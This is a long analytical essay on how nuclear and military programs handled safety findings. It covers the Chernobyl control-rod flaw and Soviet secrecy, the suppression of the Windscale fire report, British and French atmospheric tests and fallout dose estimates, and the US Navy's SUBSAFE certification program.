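On 9 September 1982 a fuel channel ruptured at Chernobyl Unit 1 during a trial run after maintenance. The next day the KGB's Kiev office sent Moscow a message marked secret and urgent, which the Wilson Center has published as *Report of KGB’s Governance about the Emergency Stop* (1982). According to the message, the channel, one of about 1,640, burst when the reactor reached 20 percent power, and water wetted part of the graphite. Specialists were looking for the cause and expected to replace the channel in five days. The message reported no high contamination of the plant's working areas. A deputy chief of the Ukrainian KGB told a subordinate to monitor the plant daily and brief him personally.

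The KGB message reported a burst channel whose cause was still unknown and did not mention the void coefficient or the rods, so it does not prove, as the Wilson Center's editors claim, that the Soviet government knew about the plant's deficiencies before 1986. It is better evidence of how information traveled. News of an accident reached the security services in Moscow within a day, but more than ten years after the Leningrad accident, the staff at Chernobyl still had not learned its nature and causes.

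INSAG found that the accidents of 1975 and 1982 were signs of major weaknesses in the RBMK and had led to very limited changes at most.

### Ignalina and Chernobyl 4, December 1983

Physicists found the positive scram effect in November and December 1983, when they tested the control rods of two new reactors, Ignalina Unit 1 in Lithuania and Chernobyl Unit 4. On 23 December the Kurchatov Institute wrote to warn that if power fell to 50 percent, for example after a turbine trip, an emergency shutdown might add reactivity, and that a more thorough analysis would probably "reveal other dangerous situations". It asked the designers to remove the lower column of water and to study accidents using the rods' measured behavior. In the meantime, it wanted the rules to limit how many rods the operators could fully raise.

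On 2 February 1984, the chief designer's institute told other organizations and every plant with an RBMK that it intended to allow no more than 150 fully raised control rods, with the rest inserted at least half a meter into the core. The limit never came into force, and the 1984 operating procedures for Chernobyl Units 3 and 4 do not contain it.

The limit would have given little protection anyway. Shteynberg's commission calculated that a crew could have obeyed it with a margin of only three to five rods, lower than the margin on the night of the accident. The designers either had not worked out how large the effect could be or had chosen a limit that the plants could easily meet.

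| Fix | First proposed | At Chernobyl 4 in April 1986 | After the accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, faster shutdown system | 1976 | None | 24 extra rods at each reactor, acting within 2.5 seconds |
| Short rods that enter from below in an emergency | February 1977 | None | Part of the official program of improvements |
| Rods with no water column beneath them | December 1983 | Old rods still in use | New rods at all RBMKs |
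| Limit on fully raised rods | December 1983 | No limit | Rods at least 1.2 meters into the core, except the short ones |

The designers' 1977 proposal was meant to offset the reactivity that the rods added. This suggests they knew of the effect, at least on paper, six years before the tests, although Shteynberg's commission writes elsewhere that they had not foreseen it in the original design.

In December 1984 a council of senior scientists and officials approved measures to bring the older RBMKs partly into line with the safety rules. The experts who drafted the measures did not address some of the design features that later played a part in the Chernobyl accident. INSAG found a widespread belief that the conditions in which the control rods were dangerous would never arise.

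### The night of the test

Unit 4 had gone into service in December 1983 without one of its required safety tests. The test was meant to show that, if the plant lost outside power, a turbine that was still spinning down could supply electricity to some of the emergency pumps. Engineers at Chernobyl had tried this in 1982 and found the voltage control inadequate. They tried again in 1984 and 1985, and scheduled another attempt for 25 April 1986.

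A grid controller in Kiev asked the plant to keep supplying power that afternoon, which delayed the test into the night. As the operators reduced power, the reactor's output dropped to about 30 megawatts of heat, and xenon began to suppress the reaction. They withdrew control rods until output recovered to 200 megawatts, but the test plan called for 700. By then the reactivity margin was equivalent to about 8 control rods, and the cooling water was entering the core only three degrees below boiling, so a small rise in power could fill the lower core with steam.

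The test began at 01:23:04. Shteynberg's commission found nothing in the next 36 seconds that required the operators to intervene. Then one of them pressed the shutdown button, for a reason nobody has established. Alarms for excessive power sounded three seconds later, and within nine seconds the instruments registered a burst fuel channel. In one set of calculations, the reactor's total power increases 31- to 64-fold in six and a half seconds, depending on small differences in its starting state.

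INSAG was less sure than the commission that the rods set off the accident. It thought falling coolant flow had probably added some reactivity first, and that the rods were probably decisive. But it did not think the exact trigger mattered much, since a pump failure or a broken channel could also have destroyed the reactor.

A crew could have reached a similar state without breaking any rule. The procedures allowed the automatic controls to cut a reactor from full power to 200 or 300 megawatts after a fault. If the margin had been 26 rods beforehand, xenon could have reduced it to below 15 in about an hour. The rules then required an immediate shutdown, which could have made the reactor run away.

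### How operator error became the official cause

Soviet experts disagreed about the cause of the Chernobyl accident from the start. On 1 May 1986 V. P. Volkov, who led the Kurchatov Institute's group on RBMK safety, told the institute's director, Anatoly Aleksandrov, that the reactor's design, including its control rods, was at fault, not the operators' actions. On 9 May he also wrote to the country's leaders. His account is more credible because he was accusing his own institute. A commission under the weapons ministry's first deputy minister blamed a failure of coolant circulation, but the pumps' designers and others had ruled this out by the end of May. A group at the Ministry of Power, which ran the plants and so had reason to blame the designers, listed the faulty rods, the void coefficient and the lack of information for operators, along with the staff's violation of the reactivity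 margin.

Aleksandrov chaired the two meetings, on 2 and 17 June, at which the interdepartmental council on nuclear power ruled on the causes of the accident. According to Shteynberg's commission, the council paid too little attention to calculations that pointed to the reactor's design and blamed the accident entirely on staff errors. Aleksandrov's institute had been the scientific manager of the RBMK, so he was presiding over a judgment on its work.

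The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, discussed Chernobyl on 3 July. *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019), a collection of Soviet documents from the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, describes a rare open fight in which agencies blamed one another. Mikhail Gorbachev attacked the nuclear industry's leaders and scientists for decisions the party had approved, such as building power stations near cities, and ordered the removal of several ministers. Notes by his aide Anatoly Chernyaev show the leaders preoccupied with how the West would judge the Soviet system. The Archive's summaries of the meeting do not mention the control rods. But the leaders had Volkov's letter, so somebody near the top could have known of the design explanation two months earlier.

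Five days after the meeting, the KGB listed 26 kinds of information about the accident that officials should classify. The first item in the Wilson Center's *Inventory of Information Subject to Classification on Issues related to the Accident* (1986) is "information revealing the true causes of the accident". The KGB may have meant any account of the cause that the government had not approved, which would be less sinister than the wording suggests. It is harder to defend classifying summaries of contamination in food above the permitted limits, and of sickness among people exposed to the accident, because those at risk needed this information and it would have been of little use to an enemy.

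### The Vienna meeting and its revision

More than 500 experts from 62 countries met in Vienna from 25 to 29 August 1986 to hear the Soviet account. The Soviet delegates explained the positive void coefficient, a serious admission about a design still in use. But they left out the positive scram effect and attributed the accident to an extremely improbable combination of rule-breaking by the staff. INSAG praised the "frank and open presentation" and found the explanation plausible. It wrote its report over the following week and cautioned that a report produced so quickly would probably contain mistakes.

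Several of the mistakes in INSAG-1 made the operators look worse. Based on what Soviet experts had told the group, INSAG-1 stated that normal safety procedures forbade running the reactor for long below 700 megawatts, but no such rule existed until after the accident. It gave the minimum reactivity margin as 30 rods, the limit that Soviet authorities introduced afterward. It also said the computer gave the operators "a clear warning" about the margin just before the test. Technicians at another plant calculated that figure later from the magnetic tape, and in 1992 INSAG thought the operator probably had not known the margin at the time. INSAG-1 also criticized the crew for switching off an automatic trip, but INSAG later decided that the trip might only have destroyed the reactor a little sooner.

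The Soviet delegates may have confused old rules with new ones, but confusion is a much less plausible explanation for their omission of the control rods. Several groups of Soviet experts had identified the rods as a cause by the end of May, and within six weeks of the accident the authorities had decided to keep nearly all of them at least 1.2 meters into the core at the remaining RBMKs. In a report dated 30 October 1986, the Kurchatov Institute compared 13 possible scenarios with the plant's records and found that only the one involving the rods fitted. It also repeated the official sentence on the causes but added a clause about deficiencies in the reactor and its control rods.

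Soviet delegates' omission of the positive scram effect lasted about a year. Some Western analysts could not reproduce the power surge with the data the delegates had supplied in Vienna, so they looked for another source of reactivity and proposed the effect. Soviet experts first acknowledged it at another Vienna conference in the autumn of 1987. Hiding the evidence was difficult once outsiders knew it must exist and had enough data to test the Soviet account, as in Grossman's and Milgrom's models of disclosure. Before the accident, no outsider had both that knowledge and the data.

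After the reports by Shteynberg's commission and a second Soviet group, INSAG revised its account in 1992. It put much more weight on the reactor's design, and called it "reprehensible" that people had known of such a design defect for so long without removing it. It wrote that its first report, INSAG-1, would have been different if the Soviet delegates had revealed the features of the control rods in 1986.

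### What the operators can still be blamed for

INSAG still faulted the crew. They had let the reactivity margin fall below 15 rods for several hours on 25 April and again on the night of the test. When they could not reach the planned 700 megawatts, they changed the test on the spot instead of stopping. INSAG also thought they had raised the rods so far that an emergency shutdown would have been too weak even without the positive scram effect. It thought any responsible operator should know to avoid this.

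Shteynberg's commission agreed about the margin but would not blame the crew for running at 200 megawatts, since no document forbade it. It also noted that psychologists had studied the staff and found them typical of Soviet plants. The crew were careless by the standards they had learned, but those standards left out what they most needed to know, that pressing the shutdown button when the margin was low could increase the reactor's power.

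INSAG wrote that information about the rods had reached some designers, operators and regulators, who did not fully understand its significance and essentially ignored it. This seems to conflict with the commission's finding that RBMK staff had no idea the margin affected the emergency system. The letter of February 1984 may explain both findings. Every plant heard of a proposed restriction on raising rods, so a manager who read the letter closely could have asked about it, but nobody explained the danger to the control room staff or changed the rules they worked by.

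### Four explanations for the silence

Deliberate secrecy best explains the events after the accident. The experts had the finding, and the delegates suppressed it by leaving it out when they addressed outsiders, who needed it to judge whether the other RBMKs were safe. This probably endangered people less than the earlier silence, because the other plants had already received new limits. It most directly harmed the operators, since a Soviet court tried plant staff in 1987 while the official account still blamed them.

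Secrecy probably explains why operators did not learn the real cause of the Leningrad accident, though the evidence is weaker. If Shteynberg's commission was right about what the ministry's experts had understood, the official cause was a false statement that kept operators from learning about their own reactor. No order to withhold the information has been found. INSAG attributed the Chernobyl staff's ignorance to poor communication between organizations, which would be closer to neglect than to secrecy.

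Compartmentalization, the division of knowledge between bodies that did not share it, explains much of that poor communication. The weapons ministry was responsible for the reactor's design and fuel, the Ministry of Power was responsible for running most of the plants, and no single organization was responsible for the safety of a whole plant. In the threshold model's terms, the designers' ministry bore only a small share of the harm from a bad design. But compartmentalization can't explain why the chief designer's institute, which had the 1983 finding, failed to change rods it had designed itself.

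Pressure for output helps explain why the flaws went unfixed. Keeping each load of fuel in the reactor longer saved money but raised the void coefficient. A design document rejected the usual practice of dropping all the rods in most emergencies, because the plants supplied so much of the grid that sudden shutdowns were unwelcome. The RBMK was chosen for Chernobyl for the sake of speed, because its equipment was easier to get, even though the plant's specifications ranked it below two other designs on engineering and economic grounds. Fixing the reactors was expensive, since after the accident each RBMK needed up to 90 extra absorbers and richer fuel. But a written warning would have cost almost nothing, so a desire for output can explain its absence only if officials feared that operators would respond by running the reactors more cautiously.

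The remaining possibility is that the designers did not grasp the danger. Soviet computers were poor, and three-dimensional models of the RBMK became available only shortly before the accident. Shteynberg's commission writes that the designers were "well aware" of the possible dangerous consequences, but also that they had not calculated them and did not understand that they could end in disaster. The weak limit proposed in 1984 fits the second description better. The Kurchatov Institute's letter is evidence that at least some physicists saw the danger clearly, so the inaction from 1984 to 1986 was not simple neglect. Nor did anyone override a formal verdict that the reactor was unsafe, because nobody had turned the letter into one.

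The lack of that verdict may have mattered more than any single secret. Soviet rules required designers to list every departure from the safety standards and get the inspectorate's approval. The commission found that Unit 4 departed from many articles of the rules, but the safety report listed no departures, so officially there was nothing to compensate for or explain to the operators.

### Was the RBMK a national-security program?

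Soviet officials treated information about accidents as secret, and until 1984 the nuclear safety inspectorate was a division of the weapons ministry that had designed the RBMK. An inspector who rejected the design would have contradicted his own ministry. Even after 1984, the inspectorate still belonged to the state apparatus that built the plants and sold the electricity.

The strategic stakes are less obvious. In 1966 the government planned to have 11.9 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 1977, 8 of them from RBMKs. Slowing them down to replace the rods would have meant losing a great deal of electricity, but it would not have weakened the Soviet nuclear arsenal. The stakes became more political after the explosion, when the Politburo saw the accident as a test of the Soviet system in the eyes of the West. The evidence of deliberate suppression is also strongest for this later period.

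The Ministry of Power, which had no weapons to protect, also tolerated the flaws. According to a 1987 Kurchatov Institute report by Volkov, the ministry had operated unstable reactors for years without demanding proper investigations of the warning signs. A purely civilian program that put the same priority on output might well have made the same mistakes before 1986. Chernobyl is therefore weaker evidence about national-security programs than the Atomic Energy Commission's conduct over fallout, where officials were openly protecting the bomb tests.

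In 1990 A. K. Kalugin wrote that years of accident-free work with military reactors had led the designers to believe that correct operating instructions were enough to guarantee safety. The weapons ministry ran its own plutonium reactors, so their designers and operators answered to the same superiors. The Chernobyl operators worked for another ministry and had only the instructions to rely on.

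## Findings withheld to protect an alliance or from a host government

In the threshold model, a safety finding threatens one program, and the program's managers hide it only when outsiders would otherwise stop the program. An alliance gives officials a reason to hide even findings that would not stop a program. Suppose a government values an agreement at 50, and publishing an embarrassing report would cut its chance of getting one by ten percentage points. Publishing the report then reduces the expected value of the agreement by 5, however serious the finding is and whether or not the program continues.

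Testing weapons on other people's land lowers a, the share of the harm that the program bears. If V is 10, H is 100 and the testing state bears only 5 percent of the harm, its threshold is 2, so its managers would go ahead even if the harm were certain. A host that bore the other 95 percent and valued the tests just as highly would want to stop once p exceeded about one in ten. When the testing state needs the host's consent, it has more reason to mislead the host's government than any other audience.

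### Windscale and the American Congress

Windscale, on the north-west coast of England, had two air-cooled graphite reactors, called piles, that made plutonium for British bombs. Neutrons knock atoms in graphite out of place, and energy builds up as a result. The operators had to heat each pile from time to time to let this energy out gradually, a process called a Wigner release. Part of Pile No. 1 caught fire during one of these releases. Staff discovered the fire on 10 October 1957 and put it out with water the next day.

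Iodine-131 had escaped, and within days the Atomic Energy Authority, which ran the site, stopped farmers from selling contaminated milk. The ban grew to cover about 200 square miles. The limit for iodine-131 in milk, a tenth of a microcurie per liter, was meant to keep the dose to an infant's thyroid below about 20 rads. Harold Knapp later estimated that infants in St. George received 6 to 22 times that dose in 1953, when nobody restricted milk sales.

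The Authority appointed the committee of inquiry itself, with Prime Minister Harold Macmillan's approval. According to Hansard (1957), the official record of Parliament, the chairman was William Penney, who led Britain's bomb designers, and the other members were the deputy director of the Authority's research center at Harwell and two professors from the Authority's panel of engineering consultants. When an MP asked for an independent committee, Macmillan answered that all the real experts worked for the Authority in one way or another (Hansard, 1957). Penney's group interviewed 37 people, examined 73 technical exhibits and finished its *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile* on 26 October. Macmillan thought the report was honest to the point of ruthlessness, which made it a problem for him.

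Macmillan had just returned from Washington, where President Eisenhower had agreed to ask Congress to relax the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which had cut Britain off from American weapons research. Lorna Arnold, the official historian of the British program, described Macmillan's reaction to the report to an interviewer in Barnaby (1998), *No stranger to fall-out*. His private secretary had attached a note saying that the report was technical and that he would not want to read it, but Macmillan annotated every page in red. Arnold attributed this to his fear that the fire would help the Americans who still opposed cooperation. Sun, an engineer at the company that now runs the site, describes a private note in which Macmillan worried that publication might jeopardize the vote in Congress. Sun gives no source for the note, but it agrees with Arnold's interpretation.

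On 8 November the government published a White Paper instead, which still disclosed a good deal. Penney's committee wrote a less technical account of the cause for it, and the government also printed the committee's separate report on protecting workers and the public, with comments from a special committee of the Medical Research Council. According to Hansard, a minister told the Commons that the special committee judged it "in the highest degree unlikely" that anyone's health had suffered. The White Paper also included some embarrassing facts. One peer learned from it that the gear for detecting burst fuel was jammed, and he praised its frankness.

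The government withheld the original report, which gave a full technical account of how the pile was built and run. In its place Macmillan supplied an introduction, which peers quoted in a debate on 21 November, recorded in Hansard. He wrote that the report dealt with "the design and operation of a defence installation" and that publishing it would not be in the national interest. He then passed on the Authority's own summary of the cause: poor instruments and "faults of judgment by the operating staff", themselves due to weak organization.

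The blame had some basis, since Penney's committee had concluded that the operators applied a second burst of heating too soon and too rapidly. Arnold still thought it unfair, because the plant's deficiencies had made the fire "an accident waiting to happen". She said that when she was writing her history, a well-known man, whom she declined to name, pressed her to cut the passage defending the workers.

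The government released the Penney report in January 1988 under the ordinary thirty-year rule for official papers. The Authority's secretary, Mark Baker, then said that the guidance had come from "a high political level" and mainly concerned the impression that full disclosure would make on the Americans. The Los Angeles Times' *British Nuclear Accident Cover-up Stirs Controversy* quotes him and adds that officials had tried to recover every circulating copy. Learning on Screen's *Windscale accident papers released* (1988), a broadcast summary, gives another motive from the same files, to preserve public confidence in the nuclear industry.

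Macmillan's stated reason had some merit. A detailed description of a plutonium reactor could have been useful to another country, and the people living near Windscale got the information they most needed, although some complained that it came late. But the reason does not hold for the Americans. According to the *Los Angeles Times*, members of a US atomic energy team received the information in the original inquiry, so it was safe enough to share with the ally's experts. Macmillan withheld it from the British public and, it seems, from the members of Congress whose votes he wanted. This was suppression, but it was mild, because the government admitted in the White Paper that instruments, staff and organization had all been at fault.

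Congress changed the law in the summer of 1958, and Britain and the United States signed their agreement on nuclear weapons on 3 July. Macmillan published the final report of a follow-up technical committee the same day, according to Hansard (1958). The timing may be a coincidence. Once the agreement was secure, the government had no obvious reason to withhold the Penney report on the Americans' account, but it kept the report secret for another 29 years. In May 1986, twelve days after Chernobyl, an MP asked when the full report had been published, and the minister's reply in Hansard (1986) cited the White Paper and the follow-up report.

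### Who protected Australians from British tests?

Britain exploded twelve nuclear weapons in Australia between 1952 and 1957, at the Monte Bello Islands off the west coast and at Emu Field and Maralinga in the South Australian desert. Ruff (2022) writes that fallout from the major tests reached the whole continent except its far south-western corner. The British told the Australian government no more than they had to. One reason was again the American law, because the British feared that Washington would treat any leak through Australia as proof that Britain could not keep secrets.

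In 1955 Prime Minister Robert Menzies set up the Atomic Weapons Tests Safety Committee, which could object to a firing if it thought the conditions unsafe. Its members included Leslie Martin, Alan Butement and Ernest Titterton, none of whom was a biologist. Martin, the chairman, was a physicist and the Defence Department's scientific adviser. Butement was chief scientist at the Department of Supply, which ran the test range. Titterton was a British physicist who had come to the Australian National University in 1950. According to Pearls and Irritations' *The Ticking Time Bombs of Nuclear Australia*, he had been the last British scientist to leave the Manhattan Project.

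The committee asked Hedley Marston, a biochemist who ran an Adelaide laboratory for Australia's national research organization, to look for radioactive iodine in the thyroids of sheep and cattle after the 1956 tests. Marston found it in many parts of the country. His highest reported readings were 0.070 microcuries per gram of thyroid in sheep and 0.037 in cattle, and some of the highest came from animals that had grazed 1,500 miles or more from the explosions. In *The Accumulation of Radioactive Iodine in the Thyroids of Grazing Animals*, Marston (1958) stressed how unevenly the fallout had landed.

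These doses were not dangerous to the animals. One microcurie of iodine-131 per gram of thyroid delivers roughly 100 rads as it decays, so the most contaminated sheep would have received about 7 rads from the iodine still in its gland, plus whatever it had already absorbed. Marston was more concerned about strontium-90, another product of the explosions, which lodges in bone and has a half-life of about 29 years. He took the iodine as a sign that strontium-90 had also entered the food supply. In October 1956 his instruments in Adelaide also detected fallout over the city, and nobody had told the residents.

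The Safety Committee had been telling Australians that the tests were harmless, and it objected to Marston's draft. They argued through 1957, and the paper appeared in a scientific journal in 1958, about two years after the first measurements. Green Left's *Atomic fallout and the corruption of science* reports that Martin claimed thyroids collected after a Maralinga test contained no radioactive iodine, and that British officials tried to get Marston's measuring equipment back before he had finished. It concludes that either Martin or his subordinates were almost certainly lying. The newspaper is partisan, and if fallout landed as patchily as Marston said, a small batch of glands from clean pasture could have contained none. But Martin had Marston's results by then, and a reassuring statement that ignored them was misleading whatever the other glands contained.

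Weapons secrecy can't justify the objections, because the Soviet Union could have learned little from the iodine in a sheep's thyroid beyond the fact of an explosion, which Britain had announced.

Nobody with legal powers examined the committee's conduct until the 1980s. According to LABRATS, which campaigns for test veterans, an official review in 1984 had only 16 days to report and used an earlier official study as its baseline. Later that year the Australian government appointed a royal commission under James McClelland, a former judge and senator.

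*The Report of the Royal Commission into British Nuclear Tests in Australia* (McClelland, Fitch and Jonas, 1985) found that the Safety Committee had failed in many of its tasks and allowed unsafe firings, and that "at times it was deceitful". It also found that Titterton had been willing to conceal information from the Australian government and his own colleagues when he thought this served Britain and the tests, and that the precautions for Aboriginal people living near the ranges had been badly inadequate. The commission wanted Britain to pay for cleaning up the sites, and in 1993 Britain agreed to contribute £20 million.

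The finding about Titterton comes closer than anything else on record to showing a motive, but it may be too harsh. Roff (2023) questions whether the commission was fair to say that the British had planted him on Menzies. Menzies certainly wanted the tests, and Titterton may have believed that what was good for the British deterrent was also good for Australia.

The commission also supplied most of the officials' defense. Brown (2024) notes that it found the policies on radiation exposure reasonable and consistent with international recommendations at the time, even though the tests had departed from them in both serious and minor ways. A contemporary newspaper piece, *Britain has left Australia with a million-year nuclear legacy*, reported other findings that the headlines had left out. Radiation protection on the ranges had generally been well carried out, servicemen had not received large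 doses, and Australia had received more fallout from the French tests in the Pacific than from all twelve British ones. This defense applies to what officials believed about the risk, but not to their deception of the government that had appointed them.

### The French tests and the one-millisievert rule

France chose two Polynesian atolls, Moruroa and Fangataufa, as its Pacific test site on 27 July 1962, without telling the islanders. La Vie des idées (2022) asks whether Paris would have treated a site in mainland France the same way. Polynesia was a French territory with an elected assembly, so its government had far less power to refuse than Australia's did.

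The first test, in July 1966, dropped fallout on the inhabited island of Mangareva. Soon afterwards a military doctor on the survey ship *La Coquille* reported from there that it might be necessary to play down the real figures, because the islanders would lose confidence if they realized that something had been hidden from them since the first shot. The first concealment had quickly become a reason for another, and that reason had nothing to do with keeping weapons data from an enemy.

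France exploded 41 nuclear weapons in the atmosphere before it moved its tests underground in 1975. The fullest official account of the radiation doses came in 2006, some 32 years after the last of these explosions, in a book by the Commissariat à l'énergie atomique (CEA). The CEA designs France's warheads, so it was estimating the harm from its own work. The Polynesian assembly ran a separate inquiry at about the same time, but it had no comparable store of measurements and relied heavily on testimony. It approached 53 prominent people, and 36 agreed to take part (Assemblée de la Polynésie française, 2006).

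The estimates affect who receives compensation. French law compensates people who were present during the tests and later developed certain cancers, unless the state can show that they could not have received more than 1 millisievert, about a tenth of a rad, in any one year. A claim that would fail on an official estimate of 0.6 millisieverts would therefore proceed if that estimate were doubled to 1.2.

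Sébastien Philippe, a nuclear security researcher at Princeton, and two colleagues recalculated the doses using declassified documents and computer models of the fallout's path. They released their results in March 2021 and later published them as Philippe, Schoenberger and Ahmed (2022), *Radiation Exposures and Compensation of Victims of French Atmospheric Nuclear Tests*. They found that the CEA could have underestimated the highest public doses by a factor of 2 to 10. About 110,000 people, or 90 percent of the population at the time, could have received more than 1 millisievert in a year, roughly ten times as many as the government had assumed. Compensating all the eligible cancer cases could cost about 700 million euros.

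Part of the difference came from contaminated drinking water, which the CEA had not counted, according to The World (2021). The omission mattered because many families on the islands drank rain collected from their roofs. Philippe told the program he thought the government had seen how much compensation would cost and preferred to fight claims in court. But the omission could equally have been a mistake by people working from the data they had.

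The CEA stood by its figures and pointed out that international experts had reviewed them. In November 2022 it published a booklet with its own account of the tests. A member of parliament later complained in a written question to the Assemblée nationale that the booklet had cost 90,000 euros and was part of a campaign to discredit the recalculation. He contrasted this with the defense minister's admission in April 2025 that the CEA lacked the staff to process its archives properly.

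In spring 2021 the state's radiation-safety institute made a third, preliminary estimate of the doses in Tahiti after Centaure, a July 1974 test whose cloud blew over the island. The method differed from both the CEA's and Philippe's. The institute showed the work to the compensation committee in July 2022, but its director ordered a full report only after the work came up at a parliamentary hearing in May 2024. The institute's successor, ASNR (2025), published that report more than four years after the original calculation.

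The National Assembly opened an inquiry in January 2025 at the request of the parliamentary group of Polynesia's Mereana Reid Arbelot, who wrote the report published that June. According to the Assemblée nationale, the committee heard 123 people in 48 hearings, including the head of the CEA's military division, who testified under oath. Disclose's *Toxic* quotes Reid Arbelot as saying that a "culture of secrecy" had led officials to play down the radiation risks. Disclose has a stake in the findings, because the committee relied on its 2021 investigation, which was based on Philippe's work. But the conclusions had wide support. The committee's chairman, from the governing camp, joined Reid Arbelot in proposing a bill to improve compensation that December, and the Sénat notes that the National Assembly passed it unanimously.

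The officials' best defense is that the health effects were probably small. Radiation authorities usually assume a 5 percent risk of fatal cancer per sievert, which implies five or six deaths if 110,000 people each received 1 millisievert, and about 28 if each received 5. Many thousands of the same people will die of cancer from other causes. *Essais nucléaires et santé*, a review by the national medical research institute, Inserm, found no major effect on health in the available studies but could not rule one out. The defense ministry had commissioned the review, but its findings are consistent with these estimates. Officials could reasonably have believed in 1974 that a warning would frighten many people and help few. This would not justify producing an estimate that omitted drinking water, or using it to reject individual claims.

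### How overseers came to repeat the official account

Australia's Safety Committee, the French inquiries before 2021 and the British experts who investigated Windscale all depended on the program they were checking, but with different results. Penney's committee, which investigated Windscale, was made up entirely of the Authority's own people. It still wrote a candid report, because it was reporting in private to managers who wanted to know why their reactor had burned. A politician who decided what others could read softened the findings afterwards. Insiders can evidently find a fault when their employer wants it found, but their dependence matters more when their job is to reassure somebody else.

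Much of the withholding then results from money and habit, without any order to deceive. An official at Maralinga told the Australian Royal Commission that he was obliged to report problems affecting staff to the Australians, but that he also told the British because "they had the purse-strings". He was sensibly trying to get hazards fixed, yet his account suggests why an Australian committee was badly placed to press a point that the British did not want to hear.

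Dependence on the state for data is harder to escape. A French commission that was supposed to inform the public about the effects of the tests got its information from the defense ministry, subject to the laws on defense secrets, as Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Essais nucléaires de Muruoa* explains. In 2009 the government asked the International Atomic Energy Agency to review the doses in the CEA's book, and the experts broadly endorsed them. IAEA's *Rapport sur l'examen par des experts internationaux de l'exposition du public* describes a review of the CEA's published estimates, so the experts started from the CEA's account, much as the agency's advisers had started from the Soviet one at the 1986 Vienna review. According to a question put to its staff at a hearing of the Assemblée nationale, the state's own radiation-safety institute was not asked to study the pre-1975 tests systematically,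 and these included all 41 atmospheric explosions.

Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that an official dose estimate is seriously too low. An outside reviewer who has only the state's data can catch errors of method, which account for a third of the serious mistakes, but can't detect a source of exposure that nobody included. If that reviewer endorses the estimate, the chance that it is seriously low falls only to about 22 percent. Second and third reviews of the same data leave it there, however distinguished the reviewers are. An endorsement from one reviewer with separate measurements who caught 80 percent of serious mistakes, as the tests in the earlier example did, would bring it down to about 8 percent.

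Separate data also discredited the official account in both colonial and allied settings. Marston had glands from hundreds of miles away and a laboratory whose budget the Safety Committee did not control. Philippe had military documents, which he could get only after France declassified them, and weather models that did not depend on the CEA. Neither could have made much progress by rereading the official reports. The French government opened the first files from a wider declassification only in November 2022, 48 years after the last atmospheric test, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Déclassification des archives relatives aux essais nucléaires français* (2024).

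## Defense programs in which safety findings prevailed

Officials sometimes act on a safety finding about a weapon they badly want. In the 1960s the US Navy gave its engineers the right to keep any submarine in port until they were satisfied it was safe. In 1986 Congress barred the Pentagon from mass-producing armored vehicles that had not been tested under live fire. In 1990 the defense secretary removed a nuclear missile from bombers on alert in the United States because a fire might have set it off. All three decisions came late, and in each case the delay helps show what finally moved officials to act.

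### Submarines after Thresher

USS Thresher, the first of a new class of fast, deep-diving nuclear submarines, sank during a test dive on 10 April 1963 with 129 people aboard. The exact cause is unknown, but Sullivan (2003) gave a House committee the Navy's best reconstruction in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*. A pipe joint probably failed and flooded the engine room. Salt spray shorted the electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and the boat lost propulsion. The crew tried to blow the water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but moisture in the air system probably froze and blocked the pipes.

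The submarine USS Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last overhaul before it sank in 1963, inspectors tested 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, on the condition that the work did not delay the vessel. Fourteen percent were substandard, which implies more than 400 bad joints in the whole boat. There is no sign that anyone hid this result, but no rule required the Navy to keep the boat in port until inspectors had checked the other 2,855 joints, and it returned to sea.

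After the sinking, the Navy immediately restricted the depth of all its submarines, and within two months it created a program called SUBSAFE. The program covers only what keeps water out of the boat and brings it back to the surface. Other programs cover fire, weapons and the reactor.

Certification starts with the contract, which lists the SUBSAFE requirements for every part inside this boundary. Workers then produce a signed record of each weld, test and material. Sullivan told the committee that the Navy can't certify a boat without these records, however good the work is. Independent reviewers check the records, and both the shipyard and the Navy office supervising it sign statements that the work complies. Auditors from Naval Sea Systems Command, which buys and maintains the Navy's ships, inspect a sample of the work on the boat itself.

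The program manager, who answers for cost and schedule, then presents the evidence to a senior certifying official. Representatives of two other offices must attend and concur. The technical authority sets the standards and is the only office that can approve departures from them, and the safety and quality office runs the audits. Any of them can stop the process until someone resolves the problem they raise, and the official must discuss any dissent before signing. This clears the boat only for sea trials. It can operate without restrictions only after a second review that follows the trials. Anyone who later opens up a certified system has to document the work again.

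As in a licensing system, a missing record therefore keeps a submarine in port just as a bad test result does.

The offices are less independent than they sound, because they all belong to the same command. The safety office is even part of the directorate whose head certifies submarines after major overhauls. The system also weakens over time. Reviews in the mid-1980s found that people had begun to treat standards as goals, and Sullivan blamed complacency caused by success. Auditors cannot easily detect a well-made false record. In 2021 a former metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, admitted that she had falsified tests on steel castings for Navy submarines over about three decades.

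SUBSAFE's record is still impressive. The Navy lost sixteen submarines to accidents outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. In the next forty years it lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men. Scorpion had no SUBSAFE certificate, and Sullivan said the evidence indicated that the program would not have saved it. Orzalli, a retired admiral who used to chair the program's oversight committee, writes that the Navy lost no certified boat in SUBSAFE's first fifty years.

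The long-run average makes SUBSAFE look better than it should, because it includes the primitive boats of the 1910s and 1920s. Between the end of the Second World War and April 1963 the Navy lost three submarines, about one every six years. At that rate it would have lost about seven more by 2003. Even if the underlying risk had stayed constant, at least three of the four postwar losses would have fallen before April 1963 about 9 percent of the time by chance. The program also began right after a disaster, which makes the earlier period look worse. SUBSAFE probably saved lives, but the number of sinkings alone can't prove it.

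The threshold model may explain why the Navy accepted these rules in the middle of the Cold War. If a submarine sinks, the Navy loses its own crew and an expensive warship, so its share of the harm, a, is close to one. Its managers would then want to stop at nearly the same point as everyone else, and they gain very little by hiding a finding. Designers and senior managers also routinely go along on sea trials, and a refusal delays only one boat.

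A program like SUBSAFE might have prevented the Chernobyl accident. Unit 4 entered service without one of its required safety tests, and its safety report listed none of its departures from the rules. Under SUBSAFE, either omission would have blocked certification, and the Kurchatov Institute's letter about the control rods would have counted as an unresolved objection. Soviet planners might have waived these requirements to get the electricity. But SUBSAFE requires an engineer with formal authority to identify the risk before approving a waiver, so someone would have had to work out how much reactivity the rods could add.

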